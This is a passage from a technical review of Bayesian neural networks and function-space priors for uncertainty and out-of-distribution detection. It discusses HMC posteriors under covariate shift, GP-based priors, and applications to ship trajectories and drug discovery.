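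A modeller who followed the usual criteria would therefore pick the prior that is useless for detection. D'Angelo and Henning explain this with PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error on new data with high probability. For $N$ training examples, tightening such a bound means minimising

$$N\beta\,R_{\mathcal D}(q)+\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p],$$

where $R_{\mathcal D}(q)$ is the average training error under the posterior $q$, $p$ is the prior and $\beta$ is a constant. A prior restricted to functions like the true one keeps the divergence small, because the posterior does not have to move far. High uncertainty away from the data requires a prior with many different functions, most of which are wrong.

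The periodic GP's confidence is arguably justified. If the function really repeats, the GP's prediction at $x=100$ is accurate and its narrow error bars are correct, even though 100 is far outside the training distribution. The RBF model would predict about 0 there with wide error bars, which is safe but ignores the modeller's knowledge that the function repeats. On this view, OOD detection and correct prediction are different aims, and a Bayesian model needs to achieve only the second.

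I find this persuasive if the belief is true, but data from two periods cannot show that the pattern continues to the fiftieth.

The reply also depends on there being a correct answer, but when an object belongs to none of a classifier's classes, every label it can give is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped in the network's last layer, and a detector that measured distance between features had an AUROC of only 0.537.

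Li and colleagues, who include FSVI's lead author, Rudner, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies, not whether the input comes from a new distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image that is ambiguous and confident about an unfamiliar one that fits a known label well. They include Bayesian uncertainty among the remedies that don't fix this mismatch.

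### Sampling the posterior of a large network

The networks in these tests were small. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with an independent Gaussian prior of variance 1/5 on every weight. The run used 512 specialised processors. Each sample took about 70,000 steps through the data, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They offered HMC as a way to study the posterior, not as a practical method.

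On familiar images, the BNN was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. It was also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers. But a detector based on distances between a network's features did better than both, reaching 0.882 and 0.991. The BNN and ensemble scores used the confidence of the averaged prediction, not disagreement, so they do not quite test D'Angelo and Henning's idea. Still, the enormous effort to get the posterior right improved detection very little.

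The study also weakens one argument against Gaussian weight priors. The cold posterior effect, in which an artificially sharpened posterior predicts better, had suggested that these priors were wrong. Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect came largely from data augmentation, and that the ordinary posterior was close to the best without it. Gaussian, mixture and logistic weight priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews.

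Models with similar accuracy on familiar data can still differ in their uncertainty elsewhere. In a one-dimensional test, D'Angelo and Henning either shrank the weight variance as the network got wider or kept it fixed, and found that both choices fit the data equally well but gave very different error bars away from it.

Surprisingly, on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions, the HMC network was the least accurate of all the methods compared. Under strong corruption, it did worse than a single ordinary network.

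### Weights that the data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The most striking case was the strongest pixelate corruption, where the residual network with HMC was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%, although the HMC network had been 5 points more accurate on clean images.

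Their explanation uses MNIST, where the pixels near the edge are black in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to these dead pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, so they do not affect the fit and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up those pixels in a test image, the network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on. With 100 dead pixels, noise of standard deviation 1 and a weight variance of 1/100, every hidden unit receives a random disturbance of standard deviation 1. MAP training avoids this problem because weight decay pulls the unused weights to zero.

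Dead pixels are the simplest case. If all training inputs satisfy a linear equation, such as two pixels always being equal, then one combination of weights in each first-layer unit never affects the fit and keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the same holds for linear equations that every small image patch satisfies. Noise tends to break these equations, while shifting an image mostly preserves them, and the BNNs were much more vulnerable to noise than to shifts.

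The table shows accuracies on MNIST for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The variational method puts independent Gaussians on the weights, as Bayes by Backprop does.

| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
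| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The cruder approximation, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian, was far more robust than HMC. Independent Gaussians usually cannot leave one combination of weights unconstrained while constraining the others, so they lose some of the harmful randomness. A dead pixel is an exception, because the unconstrained combination is a single weight, which they can represent exactly. A closer approximation to the true posterior can therefore make a BNN with a standard weight prior less reliable on shifted data.

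Very small training sets cause a similar problem because they leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and MAP was 66.4% accurate, but HMC matched MAP when trained on 1,000.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that follows the training inputs. It gives the weights of each first-layer unit the distribution

$$\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

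where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of their patches in a convolutional network, and $\epsilon$ is small. In a direction along which the training data do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay close to zero there as they do in MAP training. The prior improved accuracy on most corruptions and made the BNN competitive with an ensemble of ten networks. It did not cure everything. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the BNN remained worse than MAP, and for a convolutional network on MNIST the prior alone helped little.

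This is nearly the opposite of what a prior for OOD detection should do. Random weights on unused directions make the plausible networks disagree when an input leaves the region of the training data, and the new prior suppresses this warning. That helps with a noisy but legible digit, since, as Izmailov and colleagues argue, a good model should not be highly uncertain about an image that anyone can recognise. For a new kind of image, the same prior would presumably remove part of the warning. D'Angelo and Henning face the same question in defining OOD inputs, because a little noise is enough to move an image off the surface on which natural images lie.

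The disagreement also did not always serve as a warning. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest impulse noise or pixelation, the small BNN with a Gaussian prior had worse log likelihood and calibration than MAP, as well as lower accuracy.

GP regression avoids this failure because its model is linear in its parameters. The random contributions therefore cancel in the average, and the mean prediction equals the MAP prediction.

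### Newer tests

Bayesian detection may help more when training data is scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding ordinary ones. This is compatible with the poor accuracy of HMC with 50 digits, because a network can detect unfamiliar inputs well even if it classifies shifted ones poorly.

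Detection also depends on how uncertainty is measured. In BNNs with independent Gaussians on the weights, *Logit Disagreement* (2025) detected unfamiliar inputs better by measuring how much sampled networks disagree about the largest class score than by using mutual information, the usual measure.

The most direct follow-up on ReLU and RBF priors comes from reinforcement learning. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed random function to each of ten trainable networks. Each network learns to cancel its random function at the training inputs, and whatever remains at other inputs is used as the uncertainty. The random functions come from either ReLU networks or single-layer cosine networks that approximate a GP with an RBF kernel.

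They sorted each of eight UCI regression data sets by one input variable and held out the middle third, which creates the kind of gap where ReLU priors did badly with two-dimensional inputs. The cosine prior had a mean AUROC of 0.844 with the better of the two length scales reported and 0.802 with the other, compared with 0.749 for the ReLU prior and 0.734 for an ensemble without random functions. The gain was largest on the power plant data (0.907 against 0.608 for the ReLU prior), while the plain ensemble was best on Energy. So the low-dimensional argument of D'Angelo and Henning holds on real tabular data, at least for gaps.

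This AUROC counted only the held-out points that the model predicted badly, so it measured whether the uncertainty could be used to detect errors in the gap. Across all test points, though, uncertainty was no more correlated with the size of the error under the cosine prior (0.176) than under the ReLU prior (0.177), and the correlation was higher for the plain ensemble (0.304).

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also used the cosine prior to guide exploration. The best length scale was 1 in a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of cancelling a rapidly varying function across many dimensions, which makes familiar states look new.

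## How the methods compare, and how they fare in applications

Five of the six approaches train or tune a network to follow a Gaussian distribution at chosen inputs. The ReLU-GP residual instead uses a formula to calculate the variance it adds at every input.

| Approach | Prior | Where it applies | Inference | Guarantee far from the data | Data resembling unfamiliar inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
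| NCP | A wide Gaussian on each output, centred on a nearby label | Training inputs with added noise | Ordinary training, or a variational Gaussian on the last layer | None | Artificial only | One more pass through the network per step |
| fBNN | A GP, or another process that can be sampled | Training inputs and random points in a box | Variational, with gradients estimated from samples | None | Optional | Many sampled functions per step |
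| FSVI and GFSVI | FSVI: the same network with random weights. GFSVI: a GP | Points from a distribution the modeller chooses | Variational, with a linearised network | None | Optional, but behind the best image results | Grows as the cube of the number of points |
| FSP-Laplace | A GP | Chosen points, redrawn at each step | Penalised training, then a Laplace approximation | None | Optional, but behind the best image results | A new training run and one large covariance calculation |
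| Tuned weight priors | A weight prior fitted to a GP | Training inputs and random points, before training | Usually sampling | None, except with special activations | None | Matching, then slow sampling |
| ReLU-GP residual | An existing weight prior plus a GP with cubic variance | Every input | Any ReLU BNN, with variance added afterwards | Equal class probabilities | Optional noise images for tuning | One more pass and a few kernel values per prediction |

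Tuned weight priors have the simplest objective, but inference remains difficult. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* notes that sampling deep networks takes a lot of computation, while the approximate posteriors that need less are not flexible enough for the complicated priors required to match a GP closely.

### Between and beyond the measurement points

A prior enforced at measurement points affects other inputs only through the shared weights, so the spacing of the points determines how much of the kernel the network can learn. Under an RBF kernel, the correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when their inputs are one length scale apart and 0.01 when they are three apart. When measurement points are three length scales apart, the covariance matrix is almost diagonal, and any shorter length scale would give nearly the same prior term. The network still learns the prior variance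 at the points, but it learns little about how smooth the function should be between them.

With one input variable, this is easy to avoid. The box that Sun and colleagues use extends the data range by half its width on each side, which doubles it. If the length scale is a quarter of the data range, eight points cover the box at a spacing of one length scale. With $d$ variables, the same spacing takes $8^d$ points, and the box spanned by the data fills only $1/2^d$ of the larger box's volume.

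| Input variables | Share of random points inside the data's own box | Points needed to cover the larger box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 |
| 2 | 25% | 64 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 billion |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | $10^{-236}$ | $10^{708}$ |

Drawing new points at every step does not solve the problem. With ten variables, 500 new points at each of 10,000 steps make 5 million, fewer than one for every 200 grid points. A tighter box hardly helps either. If it extends the range of each pixel by only 5% on each side, about one random point in $10^{32}$ falls within the data's range for every pixel. Even those points would look like static, because photographs make up a tiny part of the possible combinations of pixel values.

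Uniform random measurement points can still help in higher dimensions, as they did for GFSVI on the Boston housing data, which have 13 input variables. A network can therefore extend the constraint to inputs far from any measurement point. But the objective doesn't ensure that it will, and random pixels helped FSP-Laplace little on images.

Away from the measurement points, the architecture determines the network's behavior. The ReLU-GP residual adds variance that is known everywhere but small near the origin. None of the six methods therefore guarantees wide error bars in a gap between high-dimensional training points.

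### When the measurement points resemble the test

Real images or molecules make better measurement points than random numbers because they lie where real inputs lie. They also give the network some information about the inputs it will later receive. In classification, using them resembles outlier exposure, a non-Bayesian method that adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The empirical prior of Rudner and colleagues has much the same effect, but uses a kernel that correlates the outputs at similar points.

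Li and colleagues tested how well such training generalises by teaching a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. Similarly, outlier exposure with photographs as the outliers improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new kinds of image, but not of MNIST digits.

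Using such points therefore amounts to training for the test, to the extent that the test inputs resemble them more than they resemble the training data. With KMNIST points, testing a clothing classifier on digits is a weak test, while testing a digit classifier on clothes is a stronger one. A fair comparison would also give the extra images to the baselines, for example by training them with outlier exposure.

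Training a network to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs may reduce its accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in style or quality but still belonged to the known classes. The network had learned to be uncertain over a wide range of inputs, including some that it could otherwise have classified. FSVI kept its accuracy when real images were used as measurement points, but it was tested on clean images, which do not show this loss.

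### What happens to the mean, and what the Gaussian describes

Away from the data, the variance of an exact GP rises and its mean returns to the prior mean, but only some of the six approaches reproduce both effects. An NCP widens the prediction but centres it on nearby labels, and the ReLU-GP residual raises the variance without changing the mean. The fBNN and GFSVI pull both the mean and the variance towards the prior at the measurement points. In FSP-Laplace, the training penalty affects the mean, and the Gaussian fitted over the weights after training supplies the variance. With tuned weight priors, the posterior should reproduce both effects wherever the prior matches the GP.

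In regression, whether it is better to extrapolate or return to 0 depends on whether the trend in the data continues. Suppose a network extrapolates to 8 at an unfamiliar input, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 1, its NLPD is 25.4, while a prediction of 0 with the same standard deviation would score 1.4. If the true value is 8, the extrapolation scores 0.9 and the prediction of 0 scores 32.9. A method that raises only the variance must therefore raise it enough to cover its extrapolation errors.

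For classifiers, returning the mean to zero reduces confidence more effectively than adding variance. With two classes and a score of 5, an ordinary network is 99.3% confident. Giving the score a standard deviation of 5 lowers the confidence to about 82%, and a standard deviation of 20 lowers it to about 60%. Moving the mean to zero lowers it to 50%, whatever the standard deviation.

But the standard deviation still matters when a detector measures disagreement among networks, so two methods can make identical predictions and get very different detection scores. If every plausible network has a score of exactly zero, they all give the classes equal probability, and the mutual information is zero. The input then looks like a familiar but ambiguous one. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the averaged prediction is the same, but most of the networks are confident and disagree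 about the class, so the mutual information is 0.56 nats out of a possible 0.69.

A Gaussian prior on class scores is also harder to choose than one on a predicted quantity. A modeller who predicts flight delays can state the prior standard deviation in minutes, but class scores have no such units. The softmax can also turn a prior that looks vague in the scores into a belief that the right label is nearly always obvious. With two classes and a standard deviation of 10, about 65% of the functions drawn from the prior are more than 99% sure of one class at any given input.

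### Ships in New York Harbor

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* puts the Gaussian prior on the rate at which a ship's state changes. The data were a week of position reports from New York and New Jersey in January 2024, split into 1,589 trajectories. For each test trajectory, the program fitted a new network with 32 hidden units to between five and ten reports and predicted the next ten minutes. The training ships were used only to choose the measurement points and the kernel settings. In one version the points came from clustering ordinary ship states, and in the other they were concentrated where ships turn or slow down.

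| Model | Average error (km) | Final error (km) | Negative log likelihood | CRPS (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP for the rates of change | 4.44 | 5.67 | 29.46 | 4.57 |
| Network, weight prior only | 3.03 | 4.47 | 18.90 | 1.51 |
| With GP prior, clustered points | 2.80 | 3.97 | 19.31 | 1.46 |
| With GP prior, points near manoeuvres | 2.66 | 3.82 | 18.96 | 1.41 |

Lower is better in every column, including CRPS, which scores the whole predicted distribution. With points near manoeuvres, the GP prior reduced the average error by 12% compared with the weight prior alone. The paper also concludes that the prior improved calibration, which is consistent with the CRPS, but the negative log likelihood was slightly worse. The ranking is tentative because there were only 40 test trajectories and the standard deviation of their errors was more than 1.6 km.

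All the errors are large. A ship moving in a straight line at 10 knots covers 3.1 km in ten minutes, so a forecast that it would stay still would be off by about 1.5 km on average. The comparison did not include a simple baseline such as constant speed and course. It also used different ships from the same harbour in the same week, so it does not test how the prior behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

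### Molecules unlike those already tested

An older application, drug discovery, is closer to the problem function priors are meant to solve. Chemists have laboratory results for a small and biased selection of molecules, and they want predictions for different ones. Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, adapted FSVI to this task and called the result Q-SAVI. They took their measurement points from a pool of 2 million unlabelled, purchasable drug-like molecules, and used a prior that favoured uncertain predictions at those points.

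The data were 8,150 molecules tested against malaria parasites, 849 of them active. Klarner and colleagues divided them into training and test sets in four ways. A spectral split groups similar molecules and puts each group entirely in one set, which makes the test molecules as different as possible from the training molecules. The other three splits are by molecular weight, by core structure (scaffold), and at random. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing active molecules from inactive ones, not for detecting unfamiliar ones.

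| Split | Size of the shift | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble | Pretrained graph network | Q-SAVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.25 | 0.574 | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.606 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| Scaffold | 0.07 | 0.625 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.657 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.705 | 0.708 |

Q-SAVI was best on the two splits with the largest shifts and behind the ensemble on the other two. With a second molecular encoding, its lead over the ensemble was larger on the spectral split (0.603 against 0.571) and the weight split (0.643 against 0.594). The graph network was also pretrained on the purchasable molecules, so access to extra molecules does not by itself explain Q-SAVI's advantage. Still, an AUROC of 0.606 is only modestly better than guessing.

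The evidence on uncertainty is more mixed. On the spectral split, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) was 0.130 for Q-SAVI and 0.133 for the ensemble. With the second encoding, the ensemble had the better score, 0.110 against 0.112 for Q-SAVI.

Klarner and colleagues also used industrial data from Merck, where the test molecules came later in the research than the training molecules. From 15 data sets, they picked the three with the largest shifts and took the measurement points from the others. Q-SAVI had the lowest squared error on all three, though the comparison did not include an ensemble. On one of them, its error was 1.33, compared with 1.39 for an ordinary network.

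These measurement points are a natural choice because the purchasable molecules are the ones a chemist might test next. The modeller therefore does not have to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, which most image tasks require. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) builds a function prior for molecules differently. It pretrains a network to reproduce functions drawn from a chosen random process, then adds that network to the one that learns from the data. The paper's reasons are that ensembles with weight priors are sensitive to their settings and that earlier work found GP priors made the search for good designs more robust.

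### Small training sets and large benchmarks

Weight priors can also help when labels are scarce. Raina and Schmah trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four unfamiliar data sets. The entropy of a BNN's predictions distinguished unfamiliar inputs from digits with an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary network. The BNN used a mixture of two Gaussians as its weight prior and needed no measurement points. It also classified digits more accurately (95.2% against 88.3%), so some of the gain may come from a better fit to the digits rather than from Bayesian uncertainty.

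The advantage almost disappeared when the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Raina and Schmah centred a Gaussian prior on those weights. Their network's entropy score was 0.912, compared with 0.905 for an ordinary network fine-tuned from the same weights. The mutual information score fell to 0.687, from 0.904 on the digits. Raina and Schmah blame the simpler prior, but the data, architecture and pretraining also changed.

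Larger benchmarks have concentrated on other methods. In *probly*, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from the training data, although a single network had been harder to beat at deciding which familiar images to leave unclassified. There still appears to be no independent comparison of fBNNs, GFSVI or FSP-Laplace with deep ensembles on this scale, and the results that favour these three methods come mostly from the researchers who proposed them.

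The problem persists in strong pretrained networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors that need no retraining, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, every supervised network accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on distances between features performed best for six of the eight networks, but by small margins.

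### Is detection the right test?

Li and colleagues argue that better detectors of this kind cannot solve the problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which label applies. Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show several objects. In their tests, uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

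Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard data set. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the features better. However, no detector would have the unfamiliar images to train on.

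Even an accurate measure of distance from the data may not be the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar ones follow $\mathcal N(2,1)$. The best score is the unfamiliar density divided by the familiar one, which increases with $x$ and has an AUROC of 0.92. A GP trained on plenty of familiar inputs is about equally uncertain on both sides of zero. If its uncertainty depends only on the distance from zero, its AUROC is 0.86, because it also flags familiar inputs far to the left of zero. Improving on this would require information about where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Measurement points that resemble those inputs provide some of it.

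The most direct challenge to Bayesian methods is that the posterior narrows as familiar examples accumulate, so epistemic uncertainty can vanish even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues showed this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on fixed features. As the training set grew, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

This objection applies to some Gaussian priors more than others. In a last-layer model whose training features vary in every direction, a hundred times as much data reduces the variance roughly a hundredfold at every input, including inputs far from the training data. In an exact GP, the variance away from the data can stay high however much data there is. For example, with a Matérn-1/2 kernel of variance 1 and one input variable, the variance one length scale to the right of zero is 0.86 even if the function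 is known exactly everywhere to the left of zero.

GFSVI and FSP-Laplace start from such a GP, but they represent it with finitely many weights and count the prior once for the whole data set, so the narrowing can affect them too. NCPs and fBNNs keep the prior's influence constant relative to the data, which should preserve the uncertainty at the measurement points. The ReLU-GP residual adds variance that does not depend on the amount of data.

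Some of the replies defend parts of the usual practice. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the argument but traces one benchmark's failure to a training class mistakenly included among its "unfamiliar" images. Removing that class raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so not every bad result reflects a limit on detection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes the critique but still finds detection a useful complementary test. Of three measures of epistemic uncertainty for CIFAR-10, mutual information separated unfamiliar images best, though the paper warns that this can depend on the type of shift.

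Other researchers have concluded that detection is a poor way to judge epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) reports detection scores only as a supplement and judges its method by whether it abstains on the right inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. Mutual information and the variance of a BNN's mean estimate regret, whereas the density ratio that is best for detection does not involve the labels.

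To measure regret, Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled, including the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels per image. They ranked fourteen methods, among them deep ensembles and last-layer Laplace, by how well their uncertainty identified regret and how well it detected unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for similar unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very different ones. On photographs of faces labelled with apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a function prior has made a network's uncertainty more accurate in general.

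Regret is also undefined for some inputs, because it requires a correct distribution over the labels. A photograph that belongs to none of a classifier's classes has no such distribution, so a user still needs some way to find out that none of the labels fit.
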